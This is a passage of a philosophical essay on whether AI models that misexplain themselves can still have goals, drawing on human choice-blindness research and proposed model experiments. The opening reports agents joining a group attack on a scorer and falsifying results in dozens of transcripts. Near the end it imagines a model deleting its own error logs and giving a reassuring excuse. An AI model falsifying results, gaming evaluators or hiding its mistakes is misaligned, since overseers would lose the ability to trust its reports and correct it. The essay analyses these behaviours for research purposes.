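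Some agents may have had neither motive. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues say that agents often took up whatever work was under way without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task. So the group's activity could have had a clear direction even if many of its members were just joining in, as people in a crowd may start running because everyone else is.

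Ignoring the written reasoning is probably too strict. Agents write it before they act, so one can check whether the action follows. The agent whose run ended for good had announced its experiment in advance, and its record stops right afterwards. Another agent wrote that it would keep its promise to take part in a similar experiment, but the researchers could not confirm that it did. Such checks could show which parts of the reasoning to trust, though they would be better at confirming what an agent was about to do than why.

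Anyone who judges agents by their actions instead of their explanations still has to check that the log accurately records those actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain results that agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out others that were better hidden.

The report's cautious wording seems right. It says what the attack "seemed" to be motivated by, and Gupta and colleagues' rule would allow little more without an experiment.

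### How far false explanations should lower the odds

False explanations can still count for something, and a calculation shows roughly how much. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose we know nothing else about a system and consider it equally likely to have goals or not. Suppose also that a system with goals has a 60% chance of often misexplaining itself, and a system without goals has an 80% chance. We then find that this system often does. The probability that it has goals becomes

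(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 43%.

That is a drop of only seven percentage points. The result depends mostly on the 60% chance that a system with goals would explain itself falsely. If that figure were 10%, as someone who had never heard of confabulation might assume, the same finding would bring the probability of goals down to 11%. The human experiments show that people often give false reasons while plainly having goals, which is a reason to raise the figure and so to treat false explanations as weaker evidence against goals.

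Nobody knows how often systems with goals misexplain themselves, and people are only one kind of system with goals. But if we accept a figure of 60%, a wrong self-explanation can lower the probability that a system has goals from 50% to no less than 37.5%, even if every system without goals misexplains itself.

Applying the reduction again for every new false explanation would be wrong, because a hundred examples from the same model mostly confirm the same finding, that the model often misexplains itself.

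Evidence from behaviour can easily outweigh a reduction of this size. Suppose a system also persists, switches methods and responds to difficulty and penalties, and that this behaviour is ten times as likely if it has goals as if it doesn't. That evidence alone would raise the probability that it has goals from 50% to 91%. Adding the false explanations would lower the result to 88%, assuming the two kinds of evidence are independent. The factor of ten is also invented, and for a real model most of the disagreement would be about that number.

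## Checking whether a difference between people and models justifies different verdicts

People and models differ in many ways, but only a difference that bears on goals can justify limiting the disqualification premise to models. Such a difference must show that models lack something a goal requires, or that the behaviour we took as a sign of a goal is misleading.

Suppose a new employee speaks only through an interpreter who garbles everything she says. Once we find out, we should stop relying on her explanations, but we have no reason to doubt that she wants to keep her job. Now suppose the woman hurrying to the station turns out to be a lifelike puppet that someone is steering from a van. This does change what we should say about her, because the person steering her was the one who wanted to get to the station.

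It helps to imagine a person who shares the model's feature. If we would still say she has goals, the feature alone can't justify denying them to a model, though it might matter in combination with others.

### Similar errors, different processes

Jessica Hullman objects to the "humans are imperfect reporters too" defence partly because people's reports and models' reports may look alike even though we have no good reason to think that similar processes produce them.

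She may well be right about the processes, but the parity argument uses people only as a counterexample, and a counterexample doesn't have to resemble the case in dispute. If someone argues that an animal can't be a mammal because it lays eggs, the platypus refutes the argument, whether or not that animal is a mammal. Similarly, people show that a system can misexplain itself and still have goals, even if models misexplain themselves for completely different reasons.

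Hullman's point does defeat a more ambitious argument that because people confabulate and have goals, a model that does something similar probably has goals too. That argument works only if the processes are similar. Hullman's point is also a reason not to assume that false explanations are equally strong evidence against having goals in people and in models.

The objection would be stronger if it were about behaviour. A model might persist and change its methods much as a person does, but through a process that involves no goal. We can rule out goals in the coin-tossing device because we know how it works. To rule them out in a model, we would need to say what is missing from the process that produces its actions, and why having a goal requires it.

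Having goals can't depend on the process behind self-explanations, because many animals have goals and explain nothing. In *Mind-making practices*, the philosopher Victoria McGeer (2015) gives the example of a squirrel that runs up a tree because it fears a barking dog. Following Dennett, she holds that any creature that behaves flexibly and survives must more or less conform to the norms of rational action, responding to evidence and doing what serves its needs, within the limits of what it can perceive and think. This argument doesn't apply to models, because they have never had to find food or escape predators. We therefore can't assume that a model has goals for the same reason we assume a squirrel does, and have to examine how the model behaves.

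### Words that come from inner experience

The other part of Hullman's objection concerns the meaning of words such as "intention" and "desire". She argues that we have these words partly because we notice that some of our own intentions and desires are more genuine than others. People can talk their way through a meeting on autopilot, or choose a job by following a familiar pattern even when they don't feel they want it. If we apply the words to machines because of what the machines produce, we leave out the inner experience that gave the words their meaning.

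This difference would bear directly on goals. If wanting something requires feeling, and models feel nothing, then models want nothing, however they behave.

If models lack goals because they feel nothing, their unfaithful explanations are irrelevant, since a model that reported every cause of its answers perfectly would lack goals too. That reasoning replaces the original objection with an argument about consciousness, which neither the swaps nor the hint tests can settle.

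The new argument also needs a step from how we learned a word to what the word applies to. People presumably first learned what "hot" meant by feeling fire and sunshine, but we now apply it to the centres of stars. "Pain" seems different, because it is hard to see what would be left of pain without the feeling. So it matters whether wanting is more like heat or pain.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that we can understand beliefs and desires in undemanding terms. They adopt an account from Fodor, on which someone who desires something has an internal state that represents it and that affects behaviour in the ways we expect of a desire. They think consciousness plausibly demands more than current AI systems have. But they would allow someone to attribute a desire to a model without settling whether the model is conscious, as long as they say which sense of "desire" they mean.

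Grzankowski and colleagues admit that the undemanding account might be false, or at least incomplete, as an account of human desire. Perhaps human wanting always involves some feeling. They reply that the account would still describe a real but simpler kind of mental state, which a model could have too. They call the simpler kind of belief "F-belief", after Fodor, and we could likewise speak of "F-desire". One could object that this makes the conclusion trivial, since any model that meets the conditions has F-desires by definition. They answer that the conditions aren't arbitrary, because they pick out a state with a particular function. This reply seems good enough for goal attribution, which is about explaining and predicting what a system does, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the model cares how things turn out. It also doesn't show that any actual model meets the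 conditions, a claim they offer only as a working hypothesis.

Hullman's own account of motives supports part of the parity argument. She says we feel more alive when we recognise what is really driving us, "despite the explanations we might want to assume". Before we recognise it, we have a real motive and a false explanation of it, as the parity argument requires.

Choice blindness also raises doubts about how well we can recognise a genuine desire from the inside. People defending a face they had rejected sounded about as confident and emotional as people defending one they had chosen. They may not have felt as sure as they sounded, and Hullman could add that judging a stranger's face for a few seconds is a poor example of authentic choice. Still, these people gave no sign that anything felt less genuine than usual.

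When a reader challenged her, Hullman replied that she wasn't asking people to stop using words such as "reasoning" for machines when those words are helpful. She called her post more a philosophical commentary than a call to action. This weaker position is compatible with attributing goals to models, as long as we don't assume that having goals implies having an inner life.

### Training to sound plausible

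Language models learn from text in which people give sensible reasons for what they do, and developers then train them to give answers that people like. A model could therefore learn to produce convincing explanations without learning to produce true ones.

Grzankowski and colleagues discuss arguments that use facts about a model's training to explain away its apparent mental states. They say such an argument works only if accepting the explanation from training means rejecting the mental one, and the explanation from training is the better of the two.

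Both conditions are often met for what models say about themselves. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly explains why a model would produce similar descriptions, without supposing that the model has experiences. Training on people's statements about what they want plausibly explains why a model would say "I want to help" in the same way, without supposing that the model wants to help.

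Actions are harder to explain away. Suppose a model changes a program, sees that a test still fails, and tries a different change. It could be doing what it learned from predicting the next word and also be trying to make the test pass. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the right continuation of "2 + 2 =" is also the answer to an arithmetic problem, so learning to predict text can include learning to do arithmetic. It could likewise include learning to pursue an aim. The hypothesis that the model is trying to make the test pass predicts that it will try again. The explanation from training doesn't, since it would fit equally well if the model had given up after the first failure.

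Some training may make goals more likely. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model trained this way might come to pursue task completion. It might instead acquire habits that usually earn the reward, so knowing how developers trained it isn't enough to tell whether it has goals.

Other people shape our explanations too. McGeer compares learning to understand ourselves and others to learning chess. A beginner can memorise the rules, but learns to think like a chess player through practice and correction. Similarly, people learn from others what counts as a good reason for being angry or changing their plans. The pressure to give good reasons continues into adulthood. One reader of Hullman's post complains that people at work always have to present their plans as fully thought through, and that the reasoning they give sometimes doesn't match the plan. These people still have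 goals, so giving approved reasons doesn't show that someone has none.

However, these pressures reward different things in people and models. Friends and colleagues hear our reasons and also see what we do afterwards, so they can complain when the two don't match. Someone rating a chatbot's answers often sees only text and can't check whether an explanation describes what produced the answer. We should therefore be more suspicious of a model's account of itself than of a friend's.

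*On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, an essay about a paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, reports that when DeepSeek developed R1 from an earlier model, R1-Zero, its effort to make the language of the reasoning more consistent worsened the final model's performance. The essay says that models trained to write out their reasoning "learn how to talk about reasoning, not how to reason". The example shows that readable reasoning and good performance can conflict, but it doesn't show that a model doesn't reason, let alone that it has no goals.

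### One model, many characters

Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the preferences of characters such as Macbeth and Thor, and it is unclear whether those preferences were also the models' own. A chatbot can likewise write as a patient tutor in one conversation and a ruthless pirate in the next.

The possibility that the assistant is just a part the model plays looks like a bigger problem for the claim that models have goals than the other differences, because it could mean that we have attributed a goal to the wrong thing. An actor playing Macbeth plots to kill the king but doesn't want anyone to die. If the assistant is also just a part, its apparent goals may be no evidence of what the model wants, if it wants anything.

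We can watch what an actor does when he isn't performing. He wants to remember his lines and catch the last bus home, and those wants explain what he does on stage better than Macbeth's ambition does. It is less clear what we could observe in a model apart from the roles it plays. The assistant that people usually talk to may be the best candidate, since developers have trained the model to adopt that role by default. The leanings that G. and Lindsey found in the assistant version of Llama suggest some stability, though a tendency to keep talking about the same food falls well short of a goal.

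Researchers could look for goals that don't depend on the role a model is playing. They might give it the same task as a tutor, as a pirate and with no assigned role, and put the same obstacles in its way each time. If it pursued the same outcome throughout, we would have some reason to attribute the goal to the model. If the outcome changed with the role, it would be safer to say that the model pursues that goal when playing that role.

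The second statement still attributes a goal. People's goals also vary with their roles. A barrister may work hard to get a client acquitted and have no such aim the following week, when she sits as a magistrate. We don't conclude that she had no goal in the first trial. We do expect her to keep other goals in both roles, such as earning a living, and we shouldn't assume the same of a model without evidence.

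Sometimes it hardly matters whether a goal belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. If a model playing a thief has access to a real bank account and tries to empty it, the bank needs to know what will happen next, and it can predict this equally well by attributing the goal to the thief or to the model.

When many copies of a model run together, it can also be unclear whether to attribute a goal to each copy or to the group. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents gave up their chance of completing their own tasks to help the group learn about the scorer. If one of them had lost contact with the others, we would expect it to act differently depending on whether the goal was its own or the group's. But this uncertainty has nothing to do with how well the agents explained themselves.

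Some false self-explanations could also arise because the model is playing a character. If Claude 3.5 Haiku was speaking as someone who had learned addition at school, its explanation that it carried the 1 fit the character, even though it misdescribed the computation. If a model playing a pirate says "I want the treasure", that could be true of the pirate but false of the model. To show that a model is wrong about its own goals, researchers would first have to decide whether its statement is about the model or the character.

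### Living up to an invented reason

People often behave as though the reasons they invented were true. Someone might take a job because the office is close to home, but say she took it because she cares about education. She may then start reading about schools and turn down a better-paid job in advertising. Her explanation was false, but it became a fairly good guide to what she did later. Perhaps people's false explanations are tied to their goals in a way that models' are not.

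The best evidence comes from experiments that follow people after a swap. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 people and 15 pairs of faces. After explaining a choice, participants rated both faces for attractiveness. They then chose again from all the pairs, without any swaps.

On ordinary trials, participants chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. On manipulated trials, they chose their original face again only 56.6% of the time, and 43.8% when they had not noticed the swap. The 56.6% is the fairer comparison because it includes the swaps that people noticed. People may be more likely to miss a swap when they have no strong preference, and a weak preference is more likely to change anyway.

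Looking at the rejected face for longer doesn't fully explain why participants came to like it more after a swap. In a second experiment with another 40 people, Johansson and colleagues gave half of them the rejected face to look at for ten seconds, without pretending that they had chosen it. These participants chose their original face again 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for participants who had received the rejected face through a swap. However, both experiments measured preferences only within a single session.

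Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, followed people for a week. They asked 140 people at Lund University to rate on a tablet, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to put the state back in charge of schools. The tablet then showed each person four of their answers, with two of them moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants had to say only what each answer meant, while the others also had to explain why they held that view.

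Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows how often their new rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original.

| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

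These figures overstate how much a false answer changes an average opinion, because participants were more likely to accept alterations to opinions they held with less confidence. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, opinions moved 12.8 points further towards the false answer than they did on unaltered statements. A week later, the difference was about 4.6 points.

When participants accepted an altered answer, giving reasons for it increased the immediate shift by another 9.6 points. But the effect of giving reasons was not significant when the researchers also counted the answers that participants had corrected. The two groups accepted altered answers at different rates, so the answers they accepted may not be fully comparable. Still, Strandberg and colleagues report fully replicating their findings with another 232 people.

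*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a change in preference that didn't last. In the study, 32 people in Singapore chose between pairs of faces on a computer. They rated each face separately about six minutes after choosing, and 25 of them rated the faces again online an average of 16 days later. The table shows how much more attractive they found the face they originally chose than the one they rejected, in standard deviations of their own ratings.

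| After choosing a face | About six minutes later | About 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| They gave no explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| They explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| They explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

After six minutes, explaining a swapped choice had weakened people's preference for the face they had originally chosen, but on average they still preferred it. After 16 days, the three groups of faces no longer differed.

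Taya and colleagues also criticise the earlier face studies by Johansson and colleagues for always having participants rate the supposedly chosen face first. People may have rated it higher out of habit, and that rating could have influenced what they did afterwards. This could explain some of the results from the first experiment, which had 40 participants. It can't explain the results of the second, which left out the ratings and still found that people were less likely to stick with their original choice after a swap.

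The studies of faces and politics may not conflict. Someone can remember an argument about schools and think about it again during the week, but has little reason to think about a stranger's face. The shift in political opinions had also shrunk a lot after one week, and might have disappeared after two. With only 25 people in the follow-up, Taya and colleagues could have missed a small lasting change.

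The participants in these studies chose faces, rated faces or marked a scale, none of which is as demanding as turning down a job. Hall and colleagues came a little closer to real life by reversing people's survey answers and then asking how they intended to vote. Johansson and colleagues describe the influence on those intentions as strong, but these were still intentions rather than votes.

### Explanations as commitments

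In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer offers a theory of why people would live up to what they say about themselves. When someone asks what we think or want, she argues, we consider what we ought to think or want in the circumstances, and then commit ourselves to it. She rejects the idea that we know our own minds mainly by observing them accurately. On her view, a self-explanation is partly a promise about what we will do. Other people hold us to it, and if our behaviour doesn't match, we can apologise, take back what we said, explain ourselves or behave differently.

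McGeer describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Moran in which a woman observes everything in her own mind with complete accuracy but has no control over any of it. She would pass every hint test, yet McGeer thinks something would be deeply wrong with her as an agent. So accurate self-explanation isn't enough to make someone a capable agent, and people who confabulate show that it isn't necessary either.

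The swap experiments fit McGeer's theory only partly. Strandberg's participants' opinions shifted even when they acknowledged a false answer without giving reasons. Johansson and colleagues prefer self-perception theory, which says that people infer what they like from what they believe they chose, much as an observer would. That inference requires no commitment. The extra shift among people who gave reasons would fit McGeer's view better, but might also occur because explaining an opinion makes it easier to remember.

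Even if McGeer is right, her theory doesn't require an agent to live up to its reasons in order to have goals. Her squirrel has goals but no reasons to live up to. The theory describes a more sophisticated agent, one we can hold responsible for what she says she wants. If models don't regulate themselves to live up to their reasons, we may be right not to rely on their stated intentions as we rely on a colleague's promise, but they could still have goals.

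### Whether models live up to their reasons

Models show something similar within a conversation, because a reason that a model invents in one reply stays in the text and can influence the next. Gemma tended to keep an answer when it could see that the answer was its own. The models in the secret-choice game stuck to a random pick once it was in the conversation, and the models that Geng and colleagues tested acted in line with their changed views.

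It is hard to say whether this amounts to commitment. A model may stay consistent with earlier text because coherent text usually does. Commitments should also survive some opposition, and most of Wu's models abandoned their choice when the user objected. But people also accepted about half of the altered political answers, and the models at least faced open disagreement.

The larger difference is in what lasts after the conversation ends. Strandberg's participants kept their changed opinions for a week without any record to consult. A model that invents a reason in one conversation normally starts the next in the same state as if it had never given one. The reason can affect later conversations only if something preserves it, such as a memory feature that saves notes or further training on the conversation.

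Suppose a woman can no longer form lasting memories. She says she is making soup because it is cold outside, and ten minutes later she has forgotten saying so. She can't make tomorrow's actions fit a reason she has forgotten, but she is clearly trying to make soup. She would struggle with a project that required remembering new commitments from week to week. A model without saved notes has a similar limitation. The aims it has in every conversation must come mainly from its training and standing instructions. These could be more stable than a person's aims, because nothing a user persuades the model to say today will change them tomorrow.

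None of the model experiments described so far directly tests whether a model lives up to a reason it has invented. One could adapt Strandberg's design:

1. Give a model a choice between two flats, with a hint that makes it choose the one it would otherwise have rejected.
2. Ask for its reasons. Suppose it says that the flat has more daylight and doesn't mention the hint.
3. Offer it new pairs without hints, in which one flat has more daylight and the other is better in ways the model usually prefers.

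In a second group of conversations, the model would only restate its choice. In a third, it would read the same explanation attributed to another model. If the model favoured daylight most strongly after giving its own explanation, that would suggest it was following its stated reason and not just responding to a mention of daylight. The researchers could then delete the explanation or start a new conversation to see whether the preference persisted.

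A positive result would remove much of this difference between people and models, at least within a conversation. A negative result would mean that a model's false reasons are less useful than a person's for predicting future behaviour, but it would not show that the model had been choosing flats without any aim.

### Reassuring explanations

Even if an unfaithful explanation doesn't disprove that a model has goals, we can't take a reassuring explanation as proof that its goals are good. Suppose a model tidying a company's files deletes a log and says it wanted to free up space. A model trying to help might say this truthfully. One trying to hide a mistake would also have a reason to say it, and one with no goals might say it because it learned in training what a sensible explanation sounds like. Because all three could easily give this explanation, it is weak evidence of which model we have.

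*On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* warns that mistaking such explanations for a view of what the model is thinking could give us "a false sense of alignment", meaning a false belief that the model's goals match ours. Anyone who cites human confabulation to argue that unfaithful explanations don't show a lack of goals should take this warning especially seriously. Their argument assumes that a model's explanations can misrepresent its goals, so they can't treat a pleasant explanation as reliable evidence of a pleasant goal.

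The company would do better to look at what else the model deleted. If the model was trying to free up space, it should have started with the largest unneeded files, so its explanation is hard to believe if it left those alone and deleted only small logs of its own errors. The company could also give it a disk with plenty of free space and see whether it still deletes the logs.

Alarming explanations need the same checks. The essay criticises a study of scheming by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, for treating chains of thought as primary evidence that models were deceptive. If the model in our example had written that it must hide its mistakes, the company would have good reason to investigate, but it would still need to find out which files the model had deleted.
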